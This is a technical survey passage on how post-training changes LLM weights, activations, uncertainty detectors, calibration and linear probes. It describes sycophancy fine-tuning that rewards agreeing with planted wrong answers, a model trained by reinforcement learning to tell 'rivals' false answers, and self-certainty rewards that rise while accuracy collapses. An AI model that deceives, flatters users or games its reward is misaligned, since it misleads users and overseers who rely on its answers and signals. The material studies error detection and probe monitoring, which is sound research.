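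Much of the apparent conflict comes from using different measures. If every singular value grows by 5%, Zhu and colleagues' measure is 0.05, but the cosine is 1 because the proportions haven't changed. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such near-uniform scaling in instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Qi and colleagues' own figures also show that supervised fine-tuning changes the weights more. In the table, the size of an update is its norm divided by the norm of the original weights. The last two columns give the largest change in any singular value as a percentage of the matrix's largest singular value, averaged over matrices.

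| Model | Update size, supervised | Update size, reinforcement | Singular-value change, supervised | Singular-value change, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner, 8B | 0.290 | 0.002 | 8.63% | 0.02% |
| OLMo-3-Think, 7B | 0.248 | 0.002 | 5.05% | 0.02% |
| MiMo, 7B | 0.189 | 0.003 | 1.60% | 0.03% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.01% |

In the first three rows, reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, and for OLMo it included a DPO stage. In the last row, both started from the base model. Starting from the base model didn't make reinforcement learning more disruptive for MiMo either, and the update size was again 0.002. Light supervised fine-tuning can also leave the spectrum almost unchanged, as in the Qwen2.5-Math row. So in both papers, the shape of the spectrum hardly changes under RLVR. Heavy supervised fine-tuning preserves the overall shape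 but noticeably changes individual singular values and their directions.

Researchers disagree about how much training changed the same two 14-billion-parameter models, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues report that the two updates were almost the same size and that their rotations had a cosine of 0.98. They conclude that the data matters more than the training method. Zhu and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning caused a larger change than reinforcement learning did.

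But the two papers name different starting models. Qi and colleagues measure changes from Qwen3-14B, which its developers had already post-trained, while Zhu and colleagues measure them from Qwen3-14B-Base. Qwen3-14B-Base looks like the right choice, because Zhu and colleagues found that 68% of the reinforcement-trained model's weights were identical to its weights. If Qi and colleagues measured from the wrong model, both of their updates include the same large difference between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-14B-Base, which would make the updates look alike whatever the training did. Their 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that the method doesn't matter.

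### How activations change when weight spectra do not

A stable weight spectrum doesn't guarantee stable activations, because the spread of a layer's outputs also depends on how the directions its weights amplify line up with the directions in which its inputs vary. If the inputs have covariance C and the layer multiplies them by W, the outputs have covariance WCWᵀ.

For example, suppose the inputs have variance 1 along one direction and 9 along another, and a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 scales the first direction by 3 and the second by 1. Both outputs then have variance 9, and RankMe is 2. If training swaps which direction is scaled by 3 and which by 1, the singular values stay the same, but the output variances become 81 and 1, and RankMe falls to 1.07.

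RLVR rotates the leading directions much less than this swap does, but its changes could accumulate across a transformer's dozens of layers. Small singular values could also change by a large fraction. If a matrix's largest singular value is 100, a change of 0.02% of that is 0.02, a fifth of a singular value of 0.1. Qi and colleagues also left out the multipliers in the normalisation layers, which can stretch activations along individual coordinates.

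They tested whether the changes in direction matter for performance. For each model, they removed the part of the update that changed the strengths of the original routes. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved mathematics scores by at least one point, the reduced model stayed within 4.3 points of the full one. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points and often got stuck reconsidering its answer. The gains from post-training therefore came mostly from connecting directions differently, which can alter activation geometry without altering the weight spectrum.

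Zhu and colleagues offer a theory of why reinforcement learning makes such small updates. The model learns from its own samples, which keeps its output distribution close to the previous one at each step. If a step changes that distribution by a KL divergence of at most K, then for small K the length of the weight update is at most about

√(2K/μ),

where μ is a lower bound on how sharply the KL divergence curves along the directions of the update. But μ is zero for a change that leaves every output the same, such as halving all the hidden states, and the bound then says nothing. The argument can explain small updates that affect behaviour, but it doesn't rule out the output-preserving rearrangements described earlier. Ordinary RLVR has no direct reason to make those, whereas a loss term on the geometry could.

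### Rewards for correct answers in latent reasoning

Latent reasoning gives a closer view of how a reward for correct answers affects hidden states. A latent reasoner feeds a hidden state back in as its next input several times before writing an answer, instead of writing out its intermediate steps. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained latent-reasoning versions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion) on school mathematics and rewarded them for correct final answers.

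Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units, produced varied attempts at a problem. The loss pulls the model's average hidden state at each step towards the states from successful attempts and pushes it away from those of unsuccessful ones. Unlike ordinary RLVR, this training acts directly on hidden states, although it doesn't reward any particular rank or spread.

They recorded six latent steps per problem, centred the vectors and computed

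r = Σⱼ σⱼ² / σ₁²,

where the σⱼ are the singular values. They call this the effective rank, but it is a different formula, usually known as the stable rank. It equals 1 when all the steps lie on one line. After training, it was lower in every combination of model, method and dataset that they report, so the reasoning steps had concentrated into fewer dimensions.

At the same time, consecutive steps differed more in direction. Both can happen together, for example if the six steps alternated between two very different vectors. Each step would then be far from the next, but all six would lie on a single line.

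Compression didn't reduce the number of problems the models could solve in several attempts. Pass@8 and pass@16 rose in all 12 combinations of model and test set, by up to 12 percentage points. This is compatible with the Tülu result, because Tülu's RLVR model was also ahead at pass@16 and fell behind only at pass@256. You and colleagues didn't test pass@256.

### Spread across questions and spread within one question

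None of these rank measurements shows what happened to the spread of answers to a single question. If we collect several answers to each of many questions, their total covariance has two parts:

total covariance = covariance of the questions' average vectors + average covariance within a question.

EigenScore and the effective rank of sampled answers are meant to measure the second part. Li et al. use one vector per text, so they have no repeated answers to measure it from. You et al. sample 16 attempts at each problem but average them before computing the rank, which removes most of the differences between attempts.

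The two parts can change independently. Suppose the questions' average vectors have variance 1 in each of four directions, so their RankMe is 4. If training reduces three of those variances to 0.1, RankMe falls to 2.2. The answers to each question could still spread as widely as before, or more widely.

Tülu's decline at pass@256 is better evidence that sampled answers became less varied, because it comes from sampling many answers to each problem. If more of those answers were also word-for-word repeats, EigenScore would fall. But pass@k measures only whether any sampled answer is correct, not how varied the wrong answers are.

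Even a confirmed fall in the spread of answers wouldn't show that the score had become worse at detecting errors, because the average score can fall whether detection improves or worsens. In the earlier example, wrong answers score 1.5 above right ones on average, and the AUROC is 0.86. If RLVR makes the model more consistent only when it is right, lowering the right answers' scores by 0.5, the AUROC rises to 0.92. If it lowers only the wrong answers' scores by 0.5, the AUROC falls to 0.76.

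## Do uncertainty signals still find errors after ordinary fine-tuning?

Light fine-tuning on question answering tends to make output-based detectors better at ranking errors, while probes on hidden states improve on some datasets and get worse on others. Broader post-training produces many more errors in which the model is nearly certain of its answer, and checking whether sampled answers agree hardly helps to find them. The evidence on geometric scores is indirect, because the main before-and-after comparison didn't include one.

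### Detectors before and after light fine-tuning

In that comparison, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, each on about 2,500 questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD or NQ-Open (Natural Questions without supporting passages). They used LoRA and two variants of it. DoRA trains the length and direction of weight vectors separately, and PiSSA starts from the largest singular directions of the original weights. One pass over the data amounts to about 40 weight updates, so this training put only mild, incidental pressure on the uncertainty signals.

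GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer was correct. On 100 TriviaQA answers, its verdict matched the majority of five human annotators 99 times.

All seven detectors used only the model's outputs. Three compared ten sampled answers, two used the probability of an answer, and two measured entropy. Answer accuracy rose by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, but most of the sampling and probability detectors improved by more than that. The largest gain, averaged across the three adapters, was about 14 AUROC points. It came from SelfCheckGPT, which counts how many samples support an answer and rose from 0.61 to 0.75 on SQuAD with Qwen. The entropy detectors improved in some settings and got worse in others.

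The same study also trained linear probes to predict correctness from the hidden state at an answer's second-to-last token. It refit the readout for each fine-tuned model, training a new probe and choosing the layer again. The table shows AUROCs before and after LoRA.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Mean token entropy | Refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.72 |
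| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.76 → 0.73 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.87 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.67 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.74 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
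| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.75 | 0.78 → 0.75 |

On NQ-Open, the refit probes got worse with every model and every adapter. Llama's scores fell from 0.753 to between 0.706 and 0.744. On TriviaQA, Llama's scores rose from 0.809 to between 0.850 and 0.864, while the other two models' scores barely changed. Small differences may be noise, because semantic entropy's standard deviation across three random seeds reached 0.07 in one setting, and no such estimate is given for the probes.

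Even so, the best choice of detector changed. The probe beat semantic entropy in six of the nine rows before training but in only two after LoRA, so a developer who chose the best detector before fine-tuning would often have chosen the wrong one for the fine-tuned model.

Semantic entropy also improved when Hu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, gaining 5 to 14 points across the nine combinations of model and dataset. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on LoRA's restriction to low-rank changes. They tried only one training configuration for each combination, and they didn't fit probes to those models.

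The study's closest evidence on whether an old threshold still works is the share of wrong answers with an uncertainty score below the model's median. On NQ-Open with Llama, with the answer's probability as the score, this share fell by up to five points from 34.7%. But the study reset the threshold to each model's own median after training, so it didn't test the old threshold directly.

### More uniform answers

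Hu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniformly worded answers. Suppose a model knows the capital of France but splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Each version has a probability of only 0.5, so the model looks uncertain. Training on short answers moves nearly all the probability to "Paris". A model that is guessing still divides its probability among several cities. Right and wrong answers therefore become easier to tell apart, even though the model has learned no new facts.

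They used the standard deviation of answer length as a proxy for this uniformity. For Llama on NQ-Open, it fell from 5.0 tokens to 1.8 after LoRA fine-tuning, while the average length fell from 11.9 to 5.3. To check whether a prompt could have the same effect without training, they gave the original model five or ten example questions with short answers.

| Llama, dataset | Standard deviation of length: original, prompted, LoRA | Semantic entropy AUROC: original, prompted, LoRA |
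|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 5.0, 9.0, 1.8 | 0.70, 0.68, 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 4.3, 4.4, 1.6 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.85 |
| SQuAD | 4.7, 2.4, 2.9 | 0.71, 0.77, 0.81 |

Detection improved only where answer length became more uniform, which fits their account. They conclude that only a change to the weights can produce the effect on the two datasets without passages, but that seems too strong. On NQ-Open, the control prompt barely shortened the average answer, to 10.9 tokens, and some answers ran to 39 tokens, while the original model's never exceeded 20. The prompt therefore failed to impose the short format there, and a better one might have succeeded. On SQuAD the prompt did impose it, and without any training, it improved detection by semantic entropy more than half as much as LoRA did.

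The proxy is also imprecise, because the standard deviation appears to cover answers to all the test questions, while a sampling detector depends on how much answers to the same question vary. A model could give long answers to some questions and short ones to others, yet still give the same answer each time it is asked the same question.

If uniformity is the explanation, EigenScore's average should fall after this kind of training, because short answers repeat word for word more often. A threshold chosen before the training would then probably miss more errors. EigenScore's AUROC could still rise, since the repeats would mostly affect questions the model can answer. Wang and colleagues found that EigenScore and semantic entropy detected errors about equally well before any such training, which makes a similar gain plausible.

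### Near-certain errors after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much less encouraging results in *The Alignment Paradox*. They compared five pretrained models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The PopQA questions are about people, places and works, many of them obscure. They matched answers against lists of accepted names and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and agreed that 98.6% were real errors.

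Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. But confident correct answers also became much more common, based on percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Right answers that are confident | Wrong answers that are confident | Confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20% → 45% | 0.9% → 10.5% | 4% → 25% |
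| Qwen3-8B | 18% → 61% | 0.4% → 12.8% | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% → 49% | 0.4% → 4.9% | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 13% → 45% | 0.6% → 4.8% | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% → 70% | 1.0% → 16.5% | 4% → 23% |

A fixed threshold of 0.95 therefore became much less reliable after post-training. About 4% of the answers above it were wrong with the pretrained Mistral-7B, compared with 25% with its post-trained successor.

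The ranking is a different matter. Treat "at least 0.95" as a yes-or-no detector, with ties counted as half. Its AUROC is

½ (1 + share of right answers that are confident − share of wrong answers that are confident).

For Mistral-7B this rises from 0.60 to 0.67, and it rises for the other four models too. Confident errors can thus become 14 times as common while the same cut gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This doesn't show that the whole ranking improved, since the pretrained models rarely reached 0.95, which made it a poor cut for them.

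The paper's tables are inconsistent, so the exact numbers may be off. The main results give the pretrained Mistral-7B an accuracy of 52.3%, but the breakdown by dataset gives 28.5% on PopQA and 45.1% on TriviaQA, which can't average to 52.3%. Using the counts in that breakdown would lower the yes-or-no detector's AUROC for Mistral-7B slightly, from 0.87 to 0.85. Both sets of counts show a large increase in confident errors.

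Huang and colleagues also followed Llama-3.1-8B through the stages of Tülu 3, where answer length stayed at about three tokens. Confident errors rose from 63 in the pretrained model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. In the closely related Tülu 3.1, RankMe rose during the first two stages and fell in the third, so a higher rank across texts didn't go with fewer confident errors.

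Part of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat format in the prompt. Removing it from the post-trained models' prompts cut confident errors from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B and from 637 to 108 for Llama-3-8B. The pretrained versions made 63 and 18. For Llama-3-8B, removing the chat format eliminated about 85% of the increase, although Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence.

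Their explanation for the rest concerns DPO. Let Δ be how much more training has raised the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

and β is a constant. Its slope, −βσ(−βΔ), gets smaller as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart even if the model has no knowledge that supports either. Their variant replaces βΔ with a ceiling once it gets large enough, which makes the slope zero from there on. After eight passes over the preference data, Mistral-7B made 2,409 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the ceiling. This supports the idea that unlimited growth of the margin matters during long DPO runs. It can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning had already quadrupled Tülu's confident errors before DPO began.

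### Detection among confident answers

These errors are particularly hard for sampling detectors to catch because the model tends to repeat them. At EigenScore's usual temperature of 0.5, 83% of resampled answers from Mistral-7B and 87% from Qwen3-8B repeated the same wrong name. To test detection directly, Huang and colleagues took 500 wrong and 500 right answers from each model, all confident. Final-layer entropy here is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, not a geometric score as its name might suggest.

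| Detector | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Agreement among samples was nearly useless for finding errors. The entropy kept a modest signal. Discarding the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

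The first row of results contains an error. The paper also reports areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.98 and 1.00 for that row, which would require almost perfect ranking. The AUROCs are more believable than those areas because the repetition rates are high.

Hidden states contained more information about these errors than agreement did. Linear probes trained on 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong confident answers had an AUROC of 0.81 at layer 31 of Mistral-7B before ten passes of DPO and, when refit, 0.80 afterwards. At layer 16, the AUROC went from 0.75 to 0.77. Refit probes could therefore distinguish right from wrong answers about as well after ordinary DPO as before. But the AUROC of final-layer entropy among confident answers fell from 0.686 to 0.615 over a DPO run.

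The near-chance figures for agreement differ from the high AUROCs in Hu and colleagues' study mostly because the two studies scored different answers. Both used the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, and confident errors were only 10.5% of that model's wrong answers. If a detector ranked every other wrong answer above every right one but ranked the confident errors at chance, its overall AUROC would be 0.895 + 0.105 × 0.5, or about 0.95. A detector can therefore have an excellent overall AUROC and still fail completely on the errors that a user is most likely to believe.

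The two studies also cover different stages of training. Hu and colleagues began with models that had already been through broad post-training, so any harm from that training was present before their study started.

### Calibration after training for agreement

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC instead measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that gives all its right answers a confidence of 0.95 and all its wrong ones 0.90 has an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated if it is often wrong.

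*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a smaller bonus for confident wording. The reward didn't include the probabilities used to measure calibration, so any pressure on them was incidental. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after neutral fine-tuning and 0.103 after training for agreement. The increase after training for agreement was well within chance (p = 0.38), so calibration didn't collapse, despite the paper's title.

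This is weak evidence that calibration is robust, because the training may not have changed the model much. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance limited the effect. After training, a correction fitted on 200 labelled questions reduced the calibration error to 0.042, compared with 0.060 for the original model with the same kind of correction. The experiment didn't test whether confidence still tended to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

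Huang and colleagues found a far larger change in calibration over full post-training. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error rose from 0.018 to 0.262. The two experiments used different tasks, prompts and amounts of training, so their results don't conflict.

### Frozen probes for harmful requests

Tsatsos' probes for harmful requests show how much rotating the activations damages a frozen probe in practice. He tested the probes on two models derived from each of four pretrained models, one fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning and the other instruction-tuned.

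In each model, he drew a line from the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. Training rotated this line by 17° to 35°, but the probe's AUROC on the kind of prompts it was trained on changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

A rotation of that size weakens a probe only slightly. If the two classes form round clouds of equal width and the line between their centers turns by an angle θ, the old probe still captures a fraction cos θ of their separation. At 30° that fraction is 87%, which would lower a detector's d′ from 1.5 to 1.3 and its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.82. At 60° the AUROC would fall to 0.70.

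On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe could find, more than predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's output. The harmfulness direction rotated about as much as 38 directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", so a correctness direction might rotate by a similar amount, though Tsatsos didn't test one.

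Changing the dataset reduced the probes' performance more than changing the model did. A threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts in the original test set caught only 19% to 34% in another, using the same model. On the second set, a classifier that used only the text reached an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes. The probes may therefore have transferred well between models partly because they detected alarming words, whose representation probably changes little from one model to the other.

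These tests had an advantage over error detection because the old and new models were given exactly the same prompts, so only the activations could change. A correctness probe evaluates the model's own answers, which fine-tuning also changes.

### Frozen probes for true statements

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tracked frozen probes that predict whether a statement is true. They trained the probes on 1,600 simple statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on synthetic documents about an invented company and its AI assistant, to try to give the models one of four behaviours, such as promoting animal welfare. For each behaviour, they both trained the post-trained model directly and used grafting, which means training the pretrained model and adding the resulting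 weight change to the post-trained one.

In chat format without a system prompt, the average AUROC on Qwen3-14B fell from 0.978 to 0.899 after direct training and to 0.949 after grafting. On the larger Llama model, it fell from 0.982 to 0.939 after direct training and to 0.979 after grafting. The probes still worked, but they lost more AUROC than Tsatsos' harmfulness probes did, even though the training wasn't aimed at these statements.

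The input format made a large difference. For the worst of the four behaviours on Qwen, direct training lowered the AUROC to 0.835 in chat format but only to 0.968 when the model read the bare statement. A frozen probe can therefore pass a check on bare statements and do considerably worse in chat, the format people use.

The training recipe also mattered. When Nutter and colleagues put a special tag at the start of every synthetic document, the average AUROC after direct training was 0.970, close to the original. The tag apparently kept the documents' effects more separate from the model's other behaviour, and it also weakened the behaviour they wanted to install.

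A frozen probe's AUROC can fall because the model's beliefs have changed, even if the probe still reads them correctly. Directly trained Qwen models also became more inclined to treat fictional things as real. The probability they gave to the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3% to 53%. A probe that separates real from fictional things less well after this training may be reading the new beliefs correctly. An independent measure of what the model believes is needed to tell whether the beliefs changed or the probe stopped working.

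### Probe aliasing

A probe can also fail because its training examples don't determine what it learns to read. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, and the model should tell an ally its true value and a rival the opposite. When the model is answering an ally, the true bit and the correct answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these examples can't distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

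With a rival, the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for detecting the true bit has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for detecting the prescribed answer. We would therefore expect a probe that had learned the prescribed answer perfectly to have an AUROC near zero for the true bit.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave every rival a false answer in the test. On rival trials, a probe fitted only to allies had an AUROC of 0.006, while a probe fitted to both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was still perfectly recoverable after training, although the first probe's result alone might suggest that training had erased or hidden it.

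The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also stated the bit explicitly, so the probe may have just detected a retained copy of it. That is much easier than detecting whether an answer about an obscure author is correct.

Refitting can create the same ambiguity, so a refit probe isn't automatically the fairer test. In another test, Jayabahu varied only Llama-3.1-8B's system prompt, not its weights. For one prompt, a newly fitted probe and a frozen probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Across 14 system prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refit probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen one, so most of the apparent variation came from refitting.

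This problem also affects correctness probes, but less severely. Suppose that before fine-tuning, wrong answers are usually long, and the probe partly learns length. If training then makes every answer short, the frozen probe gets worse even if the model represents correctness as clearly as before. A refit probe might pick up some other correlate, such as how famous the person in the question is. The falls on NQ-Open could have a cause like this, or correctness could have become harder to read from that token. The remedy is to include long right answers and short wrong ones in the probe's training data, so that it can't use length as a proxy for correctness.

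### An experiment to reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement could arise because fine-tuning changes both the answers and the activations. An experiment could separate these two effects by saving the answers of the original and fine-tuned models, then running both sets through both models.

| | Original model's activations | Fine-tuned model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | baseline | effect of changed activations |
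| Fine-tuned model's answers | effect of changed text | both effects |

For EigenScore, each cell would need ten saved answers per question so that both models could process the same sets of answers. A correctness probe would need both a frozen and a refit version. The results should include AUROC for all answers and for confident answers alone, as well as recall and false alarms at the old threshold.

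If Hu and colleagues' account extends to hidden states, EigenScore's AUROC should improve in the bottom left cell, where only the text is new, and stay near the baseline in the top right. If AUROC fell in the top right cell instead, training would have damaged the geometry of the hidden states, and more uniform answers could be masking that damage.

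## What happens when confidence or hidden-state geometry is the reward?

Reinforcement learning can also use an uncertainty signal as the reward, so training needs no answer key. Researchers have tested this mostly with confidence computed from output probabilities. Accuracy usually rises at first and then falls, while confidence keeps growing. Rewards and loss terms that use hidden-state geometry have raised accuracy in several experiments, but there is little evidence on whether the geometry still indicates errors after training.

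### Confidence as the reward

Most of these methods use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

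One confidence reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. If the vocabulary has V tokens and token v has probability p_v, the self-certainty at one position is

−(1/V) Σᵥ ln(V p_v),

and the reward is the average over all positions in the answer. A token-level entropy reward is minus the average entropy of the same probabilities. With a vocabulary of four tokens, uniform probabilities give a self-certainty of 0 and an entropy of 1.39. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08 and 0.17. If the three unlikely tokens then drop to 0.001 each, entropy falls by only 0.14, but self-certainty rises by another 1.72. Entropy can't fall below zero, whereas self-certainty has no maximum and can keep growing after the model has in effect settled on a token.

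He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five such rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tuned the settings separately for each reward and tested the models on three sets of competition problems.

| Reward | How it scores an answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer is the group's most common one, otherwise 0 | gradual degradation |
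| Self-certainty | average distance from uniform probabilities | gradual degradation |
| Probability | product of the token probabilities | length collapse |
| Token-level entropy | minus the average entropy | repetition collapse |
| Trajectory-level entropy | average log probability of the tokens written | repetition collapse |

The probability reward favours short answers because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. If each token has probability 0.95, a ten-token answer scores 0.60 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.006. The two entropy rewards are averages, so padding can raise them. For example, if a 50-token answer has an average log probability of −0.4, adding 50 tokens of predictable repetition at −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.2 without changing the solution.

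Majority voting and self-certainty did best and didn't collapse within one pass over the data. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on the answer key. Later its reward kept rising while test accuracy fell and the reward agreed with the answer key less often. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem, and nearly every setting eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

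### Retesting certainty after training

He and colleagues suggest that averaging over length would probably reduce the bias towards short answers, but a study of programming problems casts doubt on that. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 problems. They used four certainty rewards, all averaged over tokens: self-certainty, the two entropy rewards, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. In another run, the reward depended on whether the program passed its test cases.

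| | Near the start | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Test-case reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Trajectory-level entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Responses became much shorter under all four rewards, even though none of the formulas directly favours short text. This is possibly because long reasoning contains many points where the model could continue in several ways, and leaving those out raises the average certainty. Responses were also close to the limit of 8,192 tokens at the start of training, so some shortening may have helped by letting more answers finish.

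The early gains were at least as large as those from real test cases. With the token-level entropy reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, peaked at 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% for the test-case reward at step 100. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

Jin and colleagues then retested the signal by measuring how well four certainty scores separated correct programs from incorrect ones. At step 105, they sampled eight programs per problem from each trained model, ran the test cases, and calculated the rank-biserial correlation, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1. For every certainty reward they used, the scores separated correct from incorrect programs less well than after training on test cases. Certainty had risen for both correct and incorrect programs.

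They say that this uniform rise shrank the gap between the two groups. But a uniform rise would leave the gap and the ranking unchanged, so certainty must have risen more for incorrect programs than for correct ones. The comparison is also with the model trained on test cases, not the model before training, so the difference could mean that certainty training damaged the signal, that test-case training improved it, or both. A threshold set before training would almost certainly have failed, because trajectory-level entropy fell by at least 80%.

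Some of the damage was hard to undo. When Jin and colleagues switched the reward from self-certainty to test cases at step 50, accuracy reached 15.1% within 40 more steps, about the same as training on test cases from the start. Switching at step 105 gave only 12.0%. But the model trained on token-level entropy recovered to 14.8% even when the switch came at step 105, so the lasting harm depended on the original reward.

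In a more extreme case, Lu, Yang and colleagues (*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, 2026) rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for average self-certainty while training it on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Between steps 30 and 80, self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 and accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero, while its self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0. Someone monitoring only self-certainty would have seen modest, steady improvement in both models.

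In one of their examples, the model had higher self-certainty when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The problem was to add up the proper divisors of 284 (those smaller than 284), then do the same for the total. The first sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 71 + 142 = 220, and the proper divisors of 220 add up to 284. At its best checkpoint, the model answered correctly with a self-certainty of 93.7. At the final checkpoint, it worked out that 284 ÷ 2 = 142 but left 142 off its list, checked the shortened list repeatedly, and gave a wrong answer with a self-certainty of 101.6.

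That final response was 3,641 tokens long, while the limit during training was 3,072. Some of the fall to zero may therefore come from answers that were cut off at the limit. The fall was also smaller in another of Lu and colleagues' comparisons, where accuracy under the same reward dropped from a peak of 69.7% to 62.7%.

Their method, SIF, reduced the deterioration by using self-certainty more selectively. It sorts the certainties of an answer's tokens from highest to lowest, divides them into ten windows, and averages each window. An answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows, and it gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Training ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens, so the model isn't rewarded for very short answers, and skips groups in which every answer has the same reward. In the comparison just mentioned, accuracy with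 SIF peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%.

Lu and colleagues found that the answers SIF kept for training were more accurate than the full batch, by 4.7 percentage points early in training and 2.2 points at the end. This comparison tests the filter, not how well the self-certainty score itself still ranked right answers above wrong ones.

### Why accuracy rises before it falls

Training can make a model more accurate without teaching it anything new, by making its usual answer more common. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, it gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. A single sampled answer is right 48% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60%. This helps anyone who samples one answer, but the model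 can no longer solve the other 40 questions in several attempts. Agreement between samples also no longer helps to find errors, because it was higher on the 60 questions than on the 40 and is now perfect on all of them.

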